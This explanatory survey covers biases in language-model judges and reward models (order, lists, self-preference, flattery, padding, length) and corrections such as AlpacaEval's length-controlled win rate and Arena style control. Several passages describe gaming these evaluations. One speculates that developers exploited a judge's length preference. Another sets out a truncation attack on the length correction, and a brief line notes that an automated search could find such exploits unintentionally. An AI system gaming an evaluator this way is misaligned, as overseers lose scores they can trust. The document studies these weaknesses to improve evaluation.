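Lambert places MT-Bench and AlpacaEval in the "chat era" of 2022 and 2023. Tests of agents that do post-training now use parts of Arena-Hard and HealthBench. Rank and colleagues took their creative-writing prompts from the second version of Arena-Hard and used Qwen3-1.7B as the small baseline model. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, also grades an easier subset of HealthBench. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) still reports both scores. One 4-billion-parameter base model scored 0.4% on the writing prompts and 0% on the medical ones, while its maker's post-trained version scored 49.2% and 29.6%.

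Arena-Hard's official judge is now Gemini 2.5, with GPT-4.1 as an alternative, and the choice between them matters. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the top seven models all came from its developer, OpenAI. Gemini 2.5 Pro came eighth, only slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 mini, although the Arena ranked them 1st and 34th at the time.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (November 2026) compared five model judges with human votes on 4,000 battles among nine systems. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, two judges each ordered 2 differently from the human ranking, two each ordered 6 differently, and one ordered 15 differently. The cheap models Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with people more closely than Anthropic's larger Opus and Sonnet did, both on single verdicts and on rankings. A majority vote of all five judges got 4 pairs wrong, more than either of the two best judges.

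The study also simulated judges that disagreed with people at random, but as often as the real judges did. All five real rankings fell within the range of the simulated ones. So a ranking of only nine systems can't show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic, which a researcher comparing two checkpoints needs to know.

Current judge models agree with each other less than a single model agrees with itself across repeated runs. Yorke measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 between repeated runs of GPT-4.1, 0.55 between GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.44 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Switching the judge from GPT-4.1 to Gemini moved the overall score by only 0.18 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts. A developer who trains on individual verdicts would therefore get quite different data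 from the two judges.

Judges also differ on easier material. *RankJudge* (2026) generated pairs of long conversations in which one was clearly worse by design, and the Elo ratings of the 21 judges it tested spanned nearly 1,200 points. Several models with downloadable weights beat proprietary ones.

Matters of taste are even harder to judge. For marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that the correlation between model judges' and human panels' rankings was typically no higher than 0.35 and varied by judge and prompt type. It advises against using model judges to select or rank models for such work.

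## What surface features do to a judge's verdict

Researchers test whether a judge's errors favour one model's habits by changing one feature of an answer, keeping the content the same and seeing whether the verdict changes. Keeping the content the same is the hard part, because rewriting an answer in another style usually changes what it says too.

### Order of presentation

Order is the easiest feature to test because the researcher doesn't have to rewrite the answers, only show them to the judge twice and swap them the second time. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of very similar answers, which they made by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Claude-v1 picked whichever answer came first for 75% of the pairs. The test was hard, since even people could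 not always tell the answers apart.

The order in which two answers appear has little effect on newer judges' verdicts. In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026 in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. To isolate the effect of order, the study takes the share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped and subtracts the share that change when the same prompt is repeated. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, changed 15% of its verdicts after a swap and 9% after a repetition, so the effect of order was 6 percentage points. The effect was 1 to 6 points for the five newer judges, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

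Order bias reappears in typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested were sensitive to order, by 8 to 24 points. These models typically cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges, which makes them attractive for an automated research loop. Asking in both orders, the usual remedy, removes the order effect, and the models remain far cheaper even at double the cost.

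### Lists and formatting

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models prefer lists by having a language model turn an answer into a list and then rewrite the list as prose. It compared the list with the rewritten prose instead of the original answer, so that any accidental changes from machine rewriting would affect both. The models tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and several reward models, preferred the list 89.5% of the time. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) had earlier found that GPT-4 also favoured bold text, emojis, links and exclamation marks.

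A preference for lists may be reasonable when the content is the same, because a list can be easier to read. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by setting formatting against correctness. It adds typeset equations and step headers to wrong maths solutions and leaves the correct ones in plain text, so a judge that chooses the formatted solution has clearly made a mistake.

Tests of one surface feature can easily be distorted by another. The first version of the dataset for *Judging the Judges* (2026) always put the formatted answer first, so a judge that favoured formatting looked the same as one that favoured the first position. A later version added 50 pairs in the opposite order. Length is another common problem, so when *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests other features, it leaves out pairs in which the rejected answer is more than twice as long as the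 chosen one.

### The judge's own answers

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and they had too little data to draw a conclusion. A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The measure of self-preference is

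$$D=\bar r_{\text{others}}-r_{\text{own}}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it and $\bar r_{\text{others}}$ is its average rank from the other seven. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also put that answer near the top, so its self-preference was only 0.97 places.

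When each model judged its own answer, that answer beat its competitors 65% of the time on average. The judges can't all be right about their own answers, because in any single ranking of eight answers the average is 50%. The other judges could be wrong too, and doctors have not finished reviewing the answers.

Showing the judges the models' names made self-preference slightly weaker, so the judges were probably responding to something in the text, such as a familiar style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. In that study, models judged selections instead of written text, which removed differences in style, and self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. But when selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores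 to those labelled as another's, whoever had made them.

Familiar style may not fully explain why model judges favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that were similarly predictable to the judge, using a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favours itself. Among the most predictable answers, the ratio was 1.03 on HealthBench but 1.48 on a coding benchmark.

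Judges can also favour their own wrong answers simply because they can't solve the problem, and they might be just as likely to favour another model's wrong answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts as self-preference only how much more likely a judge is to pick its own wrong answer than one from a similarly capable model.

Some models underrate their own answers. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten judges on Arena-Hard prompts. GPT-4o gave itself a win rate of 26%, although its average across judges was 42%, while GLM-4-Flash gave itself 34% against an average of 18%. Because a judge's bias toward or against its own answers can vary in size and direction, a developer has to measure it for the judge in use. This is especially important if the developer trains on text the judge wrote, since the trained model may win more often just by sounding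 like the judge.

### Flattery, emotion and confidence

To test the effect of flattery, Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Each answer had two versions, only one of which agreed excessively with the user. Model judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

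Emotional language, by contrast, makes model judges less likely to choose an answer, at least when the question is factual. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs of correct solutions, one clearer than the other, and the median 2026 judge chose the clearer solution 97% of the time. After GPT-4 Turbo rewrote that solution in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the judge chose it only 30% of the time. The cheerful version changed 44% of verdicts and the angry version 80%. Some of this effect may be due to lost clarity, which was the better solution's main advantage and which an emotional rewrite can easily spoil. There are no human verdicts on the same pairs for comparison.

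The study also added invented citations to answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with these citations, but the 2026 judges penalised them. When the citation was in the worse answer, the median judge's accuracy rose from 67% to 89%, and when it was in the better answer, accuracy fell to 31%. The judge is reacting to the citation in both cases, so the rise is not evidence of better judgement. Because the citations were fake and some were implausible, penalising them may have been reasonable, and a test with real citations would settle whether it was.

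Confidence is harder to separate from content, because "this is certainly true" and "this may be true" are different claims. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* again uses questions with known answers, making the wrong answers sound more confident and the right ones less so. This test can reveal whether confidence leads a judge to choose the wrong answer, but because both answers change, it can't show which change swayed the judge.

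### Padding

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information. They then inserted the rephrased list before the original, so a five-item list became ten items with each point made twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

The 2026 judges penalise padding. Lukassen and colleagues instructed every judge to ignore length, but padding the better answer still lowered the median judge's accuracy from 97% to 85%. The same padding raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 86% to 95%, because that judge still favoured longer answers.

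Longer answers still do better with current judges when the extra length is not artificial. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average among the eight, after allowing for the question, the judge and the model that wrote it. The longer answers may have contained more material, and judges that reward extra material and penalise repetition would produce both results.

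### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, separate these two effects. They propose that the quality a judge sees in an answer $z$ to a prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(z\mid x)\propto D(z\mid x)+H(z\mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, which includes qualities like correctness, consistency and politeness and does not depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. It is estimated with conditional entropy, which measures how much of the answer's content the prompt does not already determine. The answer with the higher $Q$ wins the comparison.

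In their main experiments, GPT-4 wrote all the answers and judged them against its own ordinary answers, so a preference for its own writing could not favour either side. They first changed desirability while keeping information mass about the same. Pasting an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers that GPT-4 had deliberately made biased, contradictory, illogical or toxic also lost most of the time.

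They then varied the amount of information in the answers without asking for anything that would make the answers less desirable. Answers won 16.0% of the time when the instruction was to be brief and 65.8% when it was to be detailed. In another test, they asked GPT-4 for answers of five different lengths and compared these with ordinary answers averaging 364 words.

| Average length in words | Win rate |
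|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

Entropy rose with length all the way to the longest answers, but the win rate did not. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for example because they are less consistent. This is plausible, but they didn't measure desirability separately here, and the term is broad enough to explain almost any loss. Entropy also doesn't measure whether information is true or useful. The experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 was not rewarding length alone, but the extra material it rewarded may still not have been worth reading.

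### When a preference for longer answers is an error

Suppose someone asks at what temperature water boils, and a judge compares a short answer with each of two longer ones.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Short | Water boils at 100 °C. |
| Added facts | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. The boiling point drops by about 1 °C for every 300 metres of altitude, so at 1,500 metres it is about 95 °C and pasta takes longer to cook. |
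| Repetition | Water boils at 100 °C. In other words, once water reaches a temperature of 100 °C, it will start to boil. So if you need to know the boiling point of water, the answer is 100 °C. |

A judge can be tested for length bias with a short answer and two longer versions of equal length, one that adds facts and one that only repeats the short answer. A judge that prefers the version with added facts to the short answer, but the short answer to the repetitive version, is responding to content. If it also prefers the repetitive version to the short answer, it has a length bias, because the extra words add no information.

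The added facts are harder to assess. They help someone cooking in the mountains, but someone checking a child's homework has to read seven times as much with no benefit, and both might type the same question. The facts also have to be right. If the answer gave 85 °C instead of 95 °C, it would be just as long and seem just as informative, and a judge that couldn't check the number might still prefer it.

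Preferring more information is an error when the information is wrong or the user doesn't need it. Hu and colleagues give an example of unneeded information. When asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 wrote more than 500 words. As a judge, GPT-4 preferred this answer to a much shorter one, while people preferred the shorter one.

Correcting a benchmark for length is difficult because extra words sometimes help the reader. A benchmark that ignores length can reward unnecessary material, but removing the whole effect of length also takes credit away from useful additions, such as mentioning altitude to someone who needs to know about it. The right correction depends on how often the extra words help, which varies from prompt to prompt.

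### Biases that people and judges share

People also tend to prefer longer answers. Hu and colleagues had 25 researchers and technology professionals compare the answers GPT-4 had judged. The detailed answers won 61.6% of the time and the brief ones 10.8%. People penalised brevity even more than GPT-4 did. In 14 preference datasets often used in post-training, the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. The Arena's voters also respond to length and formatting, so its regression includes terms for both.

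People and reward models also both prefer lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 human comparisons from the data used to train their reward models. When only one answer was structured as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In the controlled pairs, the reward models preferred lists about as often as people did.

Such shared preferences make agreement with people a poor test of a judge's validity, meaning whether it picks the better answer. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of answers, careful checking shows that the longer answer is better in 60 and the shorter in 40. Voters in a hurry choose the longer answer in 90 pairs, including 30 in which it is worse. A judge that always picks the longer answer agrees with the voters 90% of the time but is right only 60%. A judge that is always right agrees with them only 70% of the time. A developer who chose between these judges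 by their agreement with votes would pick the worse one.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the reward models' biases by training the models on extra pairs in which the biased answer lost. The models' preference for lists fell, but their disagreement with people about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. By the usual test, agreement with people, the models had become worse. That test is sound here only if people were right to prefer the lists, and more votes from the same people can't show whether they were.

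Zhang and colleagues adjust each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges, which raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81, but they acknowledge that the average will contain any bias most judges share. The 2026 judges do share some reactions. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, when an emotional rewrite changed one judge's verdict, it also changed another's 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. Adding human voters to a panel of judges should help with flattery, which people did not favour, but would do little about lists.

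## Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval's developers at first did not correct for their judge's preference for longer answers, because the people in their data had a similar preference. Then the benchmark became a public leaderboard, and model developers could raise their scores by making answers longer. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues devised a correction that uses the judge's existing verdicts to estimate what the win rate would have been if the answers had been the same length. The AlpacaEval software has reported this length-controlled win rate by default since March 2024.

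### The regression

The correction starts from a counterfactual question: what would the win rate be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's? Nobody can observe this directly. But the gap in length varies from prompt to prompt, and so does the judge's preference, so a regression can estimate how strongly the two are related. Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers the tested model $m$ to the baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ as

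$$q=\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference across prompts. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-a})$, turns the sum $a$ into a probability, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model.

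The model term is the advantage that remains after the other two terms have explained what they can.

In the length term, $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how much extra length helps this model with this judge. The tanh function makes the benefit level off. The effect reaches 0.76 of its maximum when the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, 0.96 at two standard deviations, and 0.995 at three. Tanh also treats longer and shorter answers symmetrically, so swapping the model and the baseline still turns 60% into 40%, and a model compared with itself still gets 50%.

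The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some prompts than others, such as coding prompts. Each prompt has a difficulty $\gamma_x$, which is the same for every model, and $\psi_m$ describes how strongly a model's results depend on it. One model's 805 verdicts could not reliably determine 805 difficulties, so Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulties from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then hold the difficulties fixed and fit the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model leaves the existing scores unchanged.

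The last step is to set the length difference to zero, which removes the middle term, and average the predicted probabilities over the prompts:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose the model term is −0.2, so the judge would slightly favour the baseline if both answers were equally long. On a prompt where the instruction term is zero, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. With a length coefficient of 0.8, length contributes $0.8\times0.76=+0.61$.

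$$\text{logistic}(-0.2+0.61)=0.60\qquad\text{logistic}(-0.2)=0.45$$

If the average over all prompts were the same, a model that beat the baseline with a raw win rate of 60% would lose to it with a length-controlled win rate of 45%. An answer two standard deviations longer would raise the uncorrected probability to 64%, but the corrected probability would still be 45%.

### How well it works

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer as concisely or in as much detail as possible, and compared the results with the models' ordinary answers. The baseline was always GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

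| Model | Concise answers: raw, corrected | Ordinary answers: raw, corrected | Detailed answers: raw, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 41.9% | 50.0%, 50.0% | 64.3%, 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4%, 21.6% | 15.8%, 30.2% | 23.2%, 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 18.2% | 15.7%, 25.3% | 24.4%, 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 23.0% | 18.3%, 23.7% | 24.6%, 23.2% |

The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points by giving more detail, enough to match the ordinary answers of the June 2023 GPT-4. The correction may not be at fault, because a request for detail can change an answer's content as well as its length, and the test can't separate the two.

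The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models and the Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence is suggestive. Arena voters like longer answers too, and the Arena ranking used for comparison had no correction for length. If the improvement is real, it is probably because length influenced the judge's ranking more than the voters'.

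### Which models moved

Proprietary models generally rose in the length-controlled rankings because they tended to write shorter answers. GPT-4's answers averaged 1,365 characters, compared with 2,049 for the baseline, and length control raised its win rate from 23.6% to 38.1%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, gained 20 places.

The models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Three open models fell from second, third and fourth place to tenth, eleventh and twelfth. Their answers averaged between 2,195 and 2,616 characters. Dubois and colleagues suspected that developers of open models had exploited the judge's preference for length, since AlpacaEval was an obvious target for them.

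The ranking changes fit that suspicion but don't prove it, because preference training can lengthen answers even if nobody is trying to raise an AlpacaEval score. Hu and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 2, an open model, before and after direct preference optimisation. The training improved their AlpacaEval results, but the gains were smaller when the baseline's answers matched theirs in length. A developer could therefore have benefited from the judge's bias without knowing it.

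### The truncation attack

Dubois and colleagues also tried to game their own correction. They took GPT-4's answers and cut nearly all of them down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. But in this data the very short answers lost and the full-length ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to length. Setting the length difference to zero raised the win rate to 25.9%.

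They regularised the regression by penalising large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ during fitting. The regression then attributes poor results to the model term first, and only what remains to length. The attack's score fell to 12.2%, and the scores of ordinary models barely changed.

Even 25.9% is lower than GPT-4's leaderboard scores with its answers intact, so this attack would not have been worthwhile. A milder version might be, because shortening only the answers that were going to lose anyway would barely lower the raw win rate and could still inflate the estimated effect of length. An automated search that kept whatever raised the corrected score might find such a pattern without anyone intending it.

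### Other ways to correct for length

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones that users of AlpacaEval had proposed. The length-balanced win rate averages the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length.

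| Method | Correlation with the Arena | Variation when asked for shorter or longer answers | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The variation is the standard deviation of a model's three win rates, adjusted for their size and averaged over models. With only 38 models, the small differences in correlation are weak evidence for choosing one correction over another. The corrections differ more clearly in the other two columns.

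Length balancing is unreliable when one of its two groups is small. If a model writes the longer answer on 780 of 805 prompts, half its score depends on the other 25. A developer can also cheat easily by truncating the losing answers and keeping a few excellent ones that are slightly longer than the baseline's. The shorter answers then have a win rate near 0% and the longer ones near 100%, for an average of about 50%.

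Length normalisation is less affected by truncation than the regression is, but its result doesn't behave like a win rate. For example, if a model scores 60% against a baseline, swapping the two may not give 40%.

AdapAlpaca, a method from Hu and colleagues, has the judge compare the tested model's answer with a baseline answer selected from the same length range, so it doesn't need to estimate the result of a comparison that never took place. On the question about the offensive tweet, GPT-4 and people chose the same answer once the lengths were similar.

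AlpacaEval's leaderboard is out of date. Its last official results are from December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* Researchers still correct for length on newer benchmarks, and the second version of Arena-Hard has a built-in option for it. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used this option to compare ways of training a small model. The version trained for quality alone wrote much longer answers than the versions trained with length control, which could have made the raw scores misleading. After the correction, the paper's own length-control method still scored close to the quality-only version and beat two rival methods.

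### Correcting for self-preference

The regression can include extra terms for other biases. Dubois and colleagues considered whether to add one for judges that favour their own answers, and had three models judge the same leaderboard. Each row of the table shows one judge's win rates for four models against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
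|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and neither Claude 3 Opus nor Mistral Large ranked itself first. Dubois and colleagues concluded that self-preference exists but is often smaller than the real differences between models.

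The margins varied a lot by judge, though. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 7.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, by 15.1 with Claude, and by only 2.0 with Mistral. If the two models had been closer in quality, the choice of judge could easily have decided which ranked higher.

### What the correction assumes

The main assumption is that length is not part of quality, so the fair comparison is between answers of equal length. As a result, the regression also removes the credit a model earns for useful additions. Dubois and colleagues call the assumption a simplification.

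Each model also has only one length coefficient, so the correction for extra length is the same for a simple factual question as for a request to plan a two-week holiday.

The regression also needs the length difference to vary. Suppose a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's by about three standard deviations. The tanh is then close to 1 on every prompt, so the length term is nearly constant and the data can't separate it from the model term. Because the regression penalizes $\phi_{m,b}$, it would probably count much of the benefit of length as quality.

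*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) makes the more basic objection that many prompts have no single right length. A question about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on who is asking and whether they are reading on a phone. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey word limits, then varied the limits. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, so a developer could still raise it by choosing a suitable length.

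An alternative is to state a word limit in each prompt. The limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer also serves as the baseline. Any answer over the limit loses automatically, and the judge compares the rest with the baseline as usual. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49.3% of prompts and won 29.2% of comparisons. Llama 3 70B broke it on 10.2% and won 38.5%. The limit removes the advantage of writing too much, but it also makes the benchmark partly a test of following length instructions.

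### Correcting reward models

A reward model that favours long answers will train a chatbot to write them, so developers would like to correct its scores too. The AlpacaEval regression doesn't carry over directly because it needs to know which model wrote each answer and which prompt it belongs to. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use only the answers' scores and lengths. They assume that the score of an answer $x$ is the sum of its true reward and a bias that depends on its length:

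$$r(x)=r^*(x)+b(|x|)$$

One method estimates the length bias in an answer's score from the scores of other answers of similar length, giving more weight to those closest in length, and subtracts it. Suppose a 2,000-character answer scores 5.0 and a 500-character answer scores 4.2, while the typical scores at those lengths are 4.6 and 3.1. The longer answer is 0.4 above what is typical for its length and the shorter one is 1.1 above, so the shorter answer now wins.

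The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average, and the length-controlled win rate rests on a similar assumption. But the method needs no retraining and can correct 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one ordinary processor.

The best version of the correction first subtracted a fixed penalty per character. It raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers. Huang and colleagues then used corrected scores to choose training pairs for direct preference optimisation. This raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 for Gemma 2 9B, compared with using uncorrected scores. The length-controlled win rate also gives no credit for length, so it favours the correction. The results on eight other benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge,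 are better evidence, because training lowered performance on them less when it used the corrected scores.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on five reward models. Across all answers to all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a developer choosing the best answer compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

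When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, those chosen with the correction had length-controlled win rates of 48.2% to 51.2% against those chosen without it, so the correction made little difference. A method from *One Bias After Another* (2026) did better by finding a pattern in the reward model's internal activity that distinguishes long answers from short ones, and removing it. This brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models. The chosen answers improved for four of the models, but those chosen by the fifth won only 46.2% of the time.

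Another common approach is to subtract a fixed penalty for every token during reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues tried this on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The strongest penalty shortened its average answer from 204 tokens to 170 and left its accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. But its accuracy on trivia questions without answer options fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only four training runs at each setting, and the 95% interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52%. They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, and that the reward model scored the resulting, more confident answers higher. They did not test this explanation directly.

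## Style control in arena rankings

In August 2024, many users wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranked so high in the Arena and why Claude ranked lower than they expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* attributed this partly to voters' taste for long, heavily formatted answers, and introduced a correction called style control. Like the length-controlled win rate, it includes style in the regression, but it has to work for many voters and all the models at once.

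### Adding style to the regression

The Arena's ordinary regression explains each vote by the difference between two models' strengths. Style control adds four features of the answers: their length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the values of one feature in the two answers, the regression uses the relative difference

$$z=\text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}\right)$$

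Dividing by the sum makes the same gap count for more between short answers. Twenty extra tokens hardly matter between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the fraction is 0.02, but they matter a lot between answers of 20 and 40, where it is 0.33. Normalising then puts all the features on one scale, on which a unit is one standard deviation across battles. The win probability becomes

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_A-\xi_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k)}}$$

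where $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the models' strengths, as before, and $\gamma_k$ measures how much voters reward feature $k$. The regression estimates all the strengths and style coefficients together. The leaderboard then shows only the strengths, so a model that usually writes more than its opponents loses the part of its record that the length term explains.

AlpacaEval's correction estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, using one judge's comparisons with one baseline. The Arena estimates one coefficient per style feature, shared by all models, using everyone's votes. This should make it harder to cheat by truncating losing answers, because one model's votes have little effect on a shared coefficient. But a model that fills its long answers with useful material gets the same deduction as one that pads them. The coefficient also describes an average voter, so if half the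 voters like bullet points and half dislike them equally, it will be close to zero.

### The 2024 results

Style control changed the overall ranks of several well-known models. The table shows their ranks before the correction, and after correcting for length alone, formatting alone, and both.

| Model | Original | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
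| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th.

LMSYS described length as the dominant factor. With all four features in the regression, the coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Without length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent effect of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them. Leaving out formatting raised the length coefficient only slightly, to 0.267. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference modelling, also found that controlling for formatting had less effect than controlling for length.

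Across the 20 models in LMSYS's overall table, correcting for formatting alone moved models by a total of 68 places, while correcting for length alone moved them by 40. One reason for the larger shift is that the formatting-only correction also removes some of the effect of length. Another may be that a style coefficient measures the effect of a difference within one battle, but a model's rank changes only if its answers consistently differ from its rivals'. A model could, for example, format heavily on every prompt while its answers were sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than its rivals'.

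### Emoji and tone

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added each answer's emoji count and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, so this version of the correction depends partly on a model judge.

The formula adds the style terms inside the logistic function, before the conversion to Arena points. Clayton, in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, describes the code that fits the ratings as a logistic regression using natural logarithms. The length coefficient of 0.2381 therefore converts to

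$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2381}}=0.559$$

If two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is one standard deviation longer should win 55.9% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 41 rating points. The table converts the other coefficients the same way.

| Feature | Coefficient | Win probability for equal models | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | 55.9% | 41.4 |
| Headers | 0.0290 | 50.7% | 5.0 |
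| Lists | 0.0201 | 50.5% | 3.5 |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | 50.3% | 2.3 |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | 49.9% | −0.7 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 49.9% | −0.6 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | 48.9% | −7.4 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | 49.4% | −4.5 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 50.4% | 2.5 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 50.7% | 5.0 |

Tone looks much more important in the raw votes, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Those percentages don't control for which models wrote the answers or how long they were. When Chen and colleagues left length and formatting out of the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.0285 to 0.0419, so very positive answers probably tended to be longer or more heavily formatted. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to prompts such as "Roast me", where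 the user wants rudeness.

The extended correction lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a plainer style. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena described the Maverick version as customised for human preference.

### What the default ranking controls

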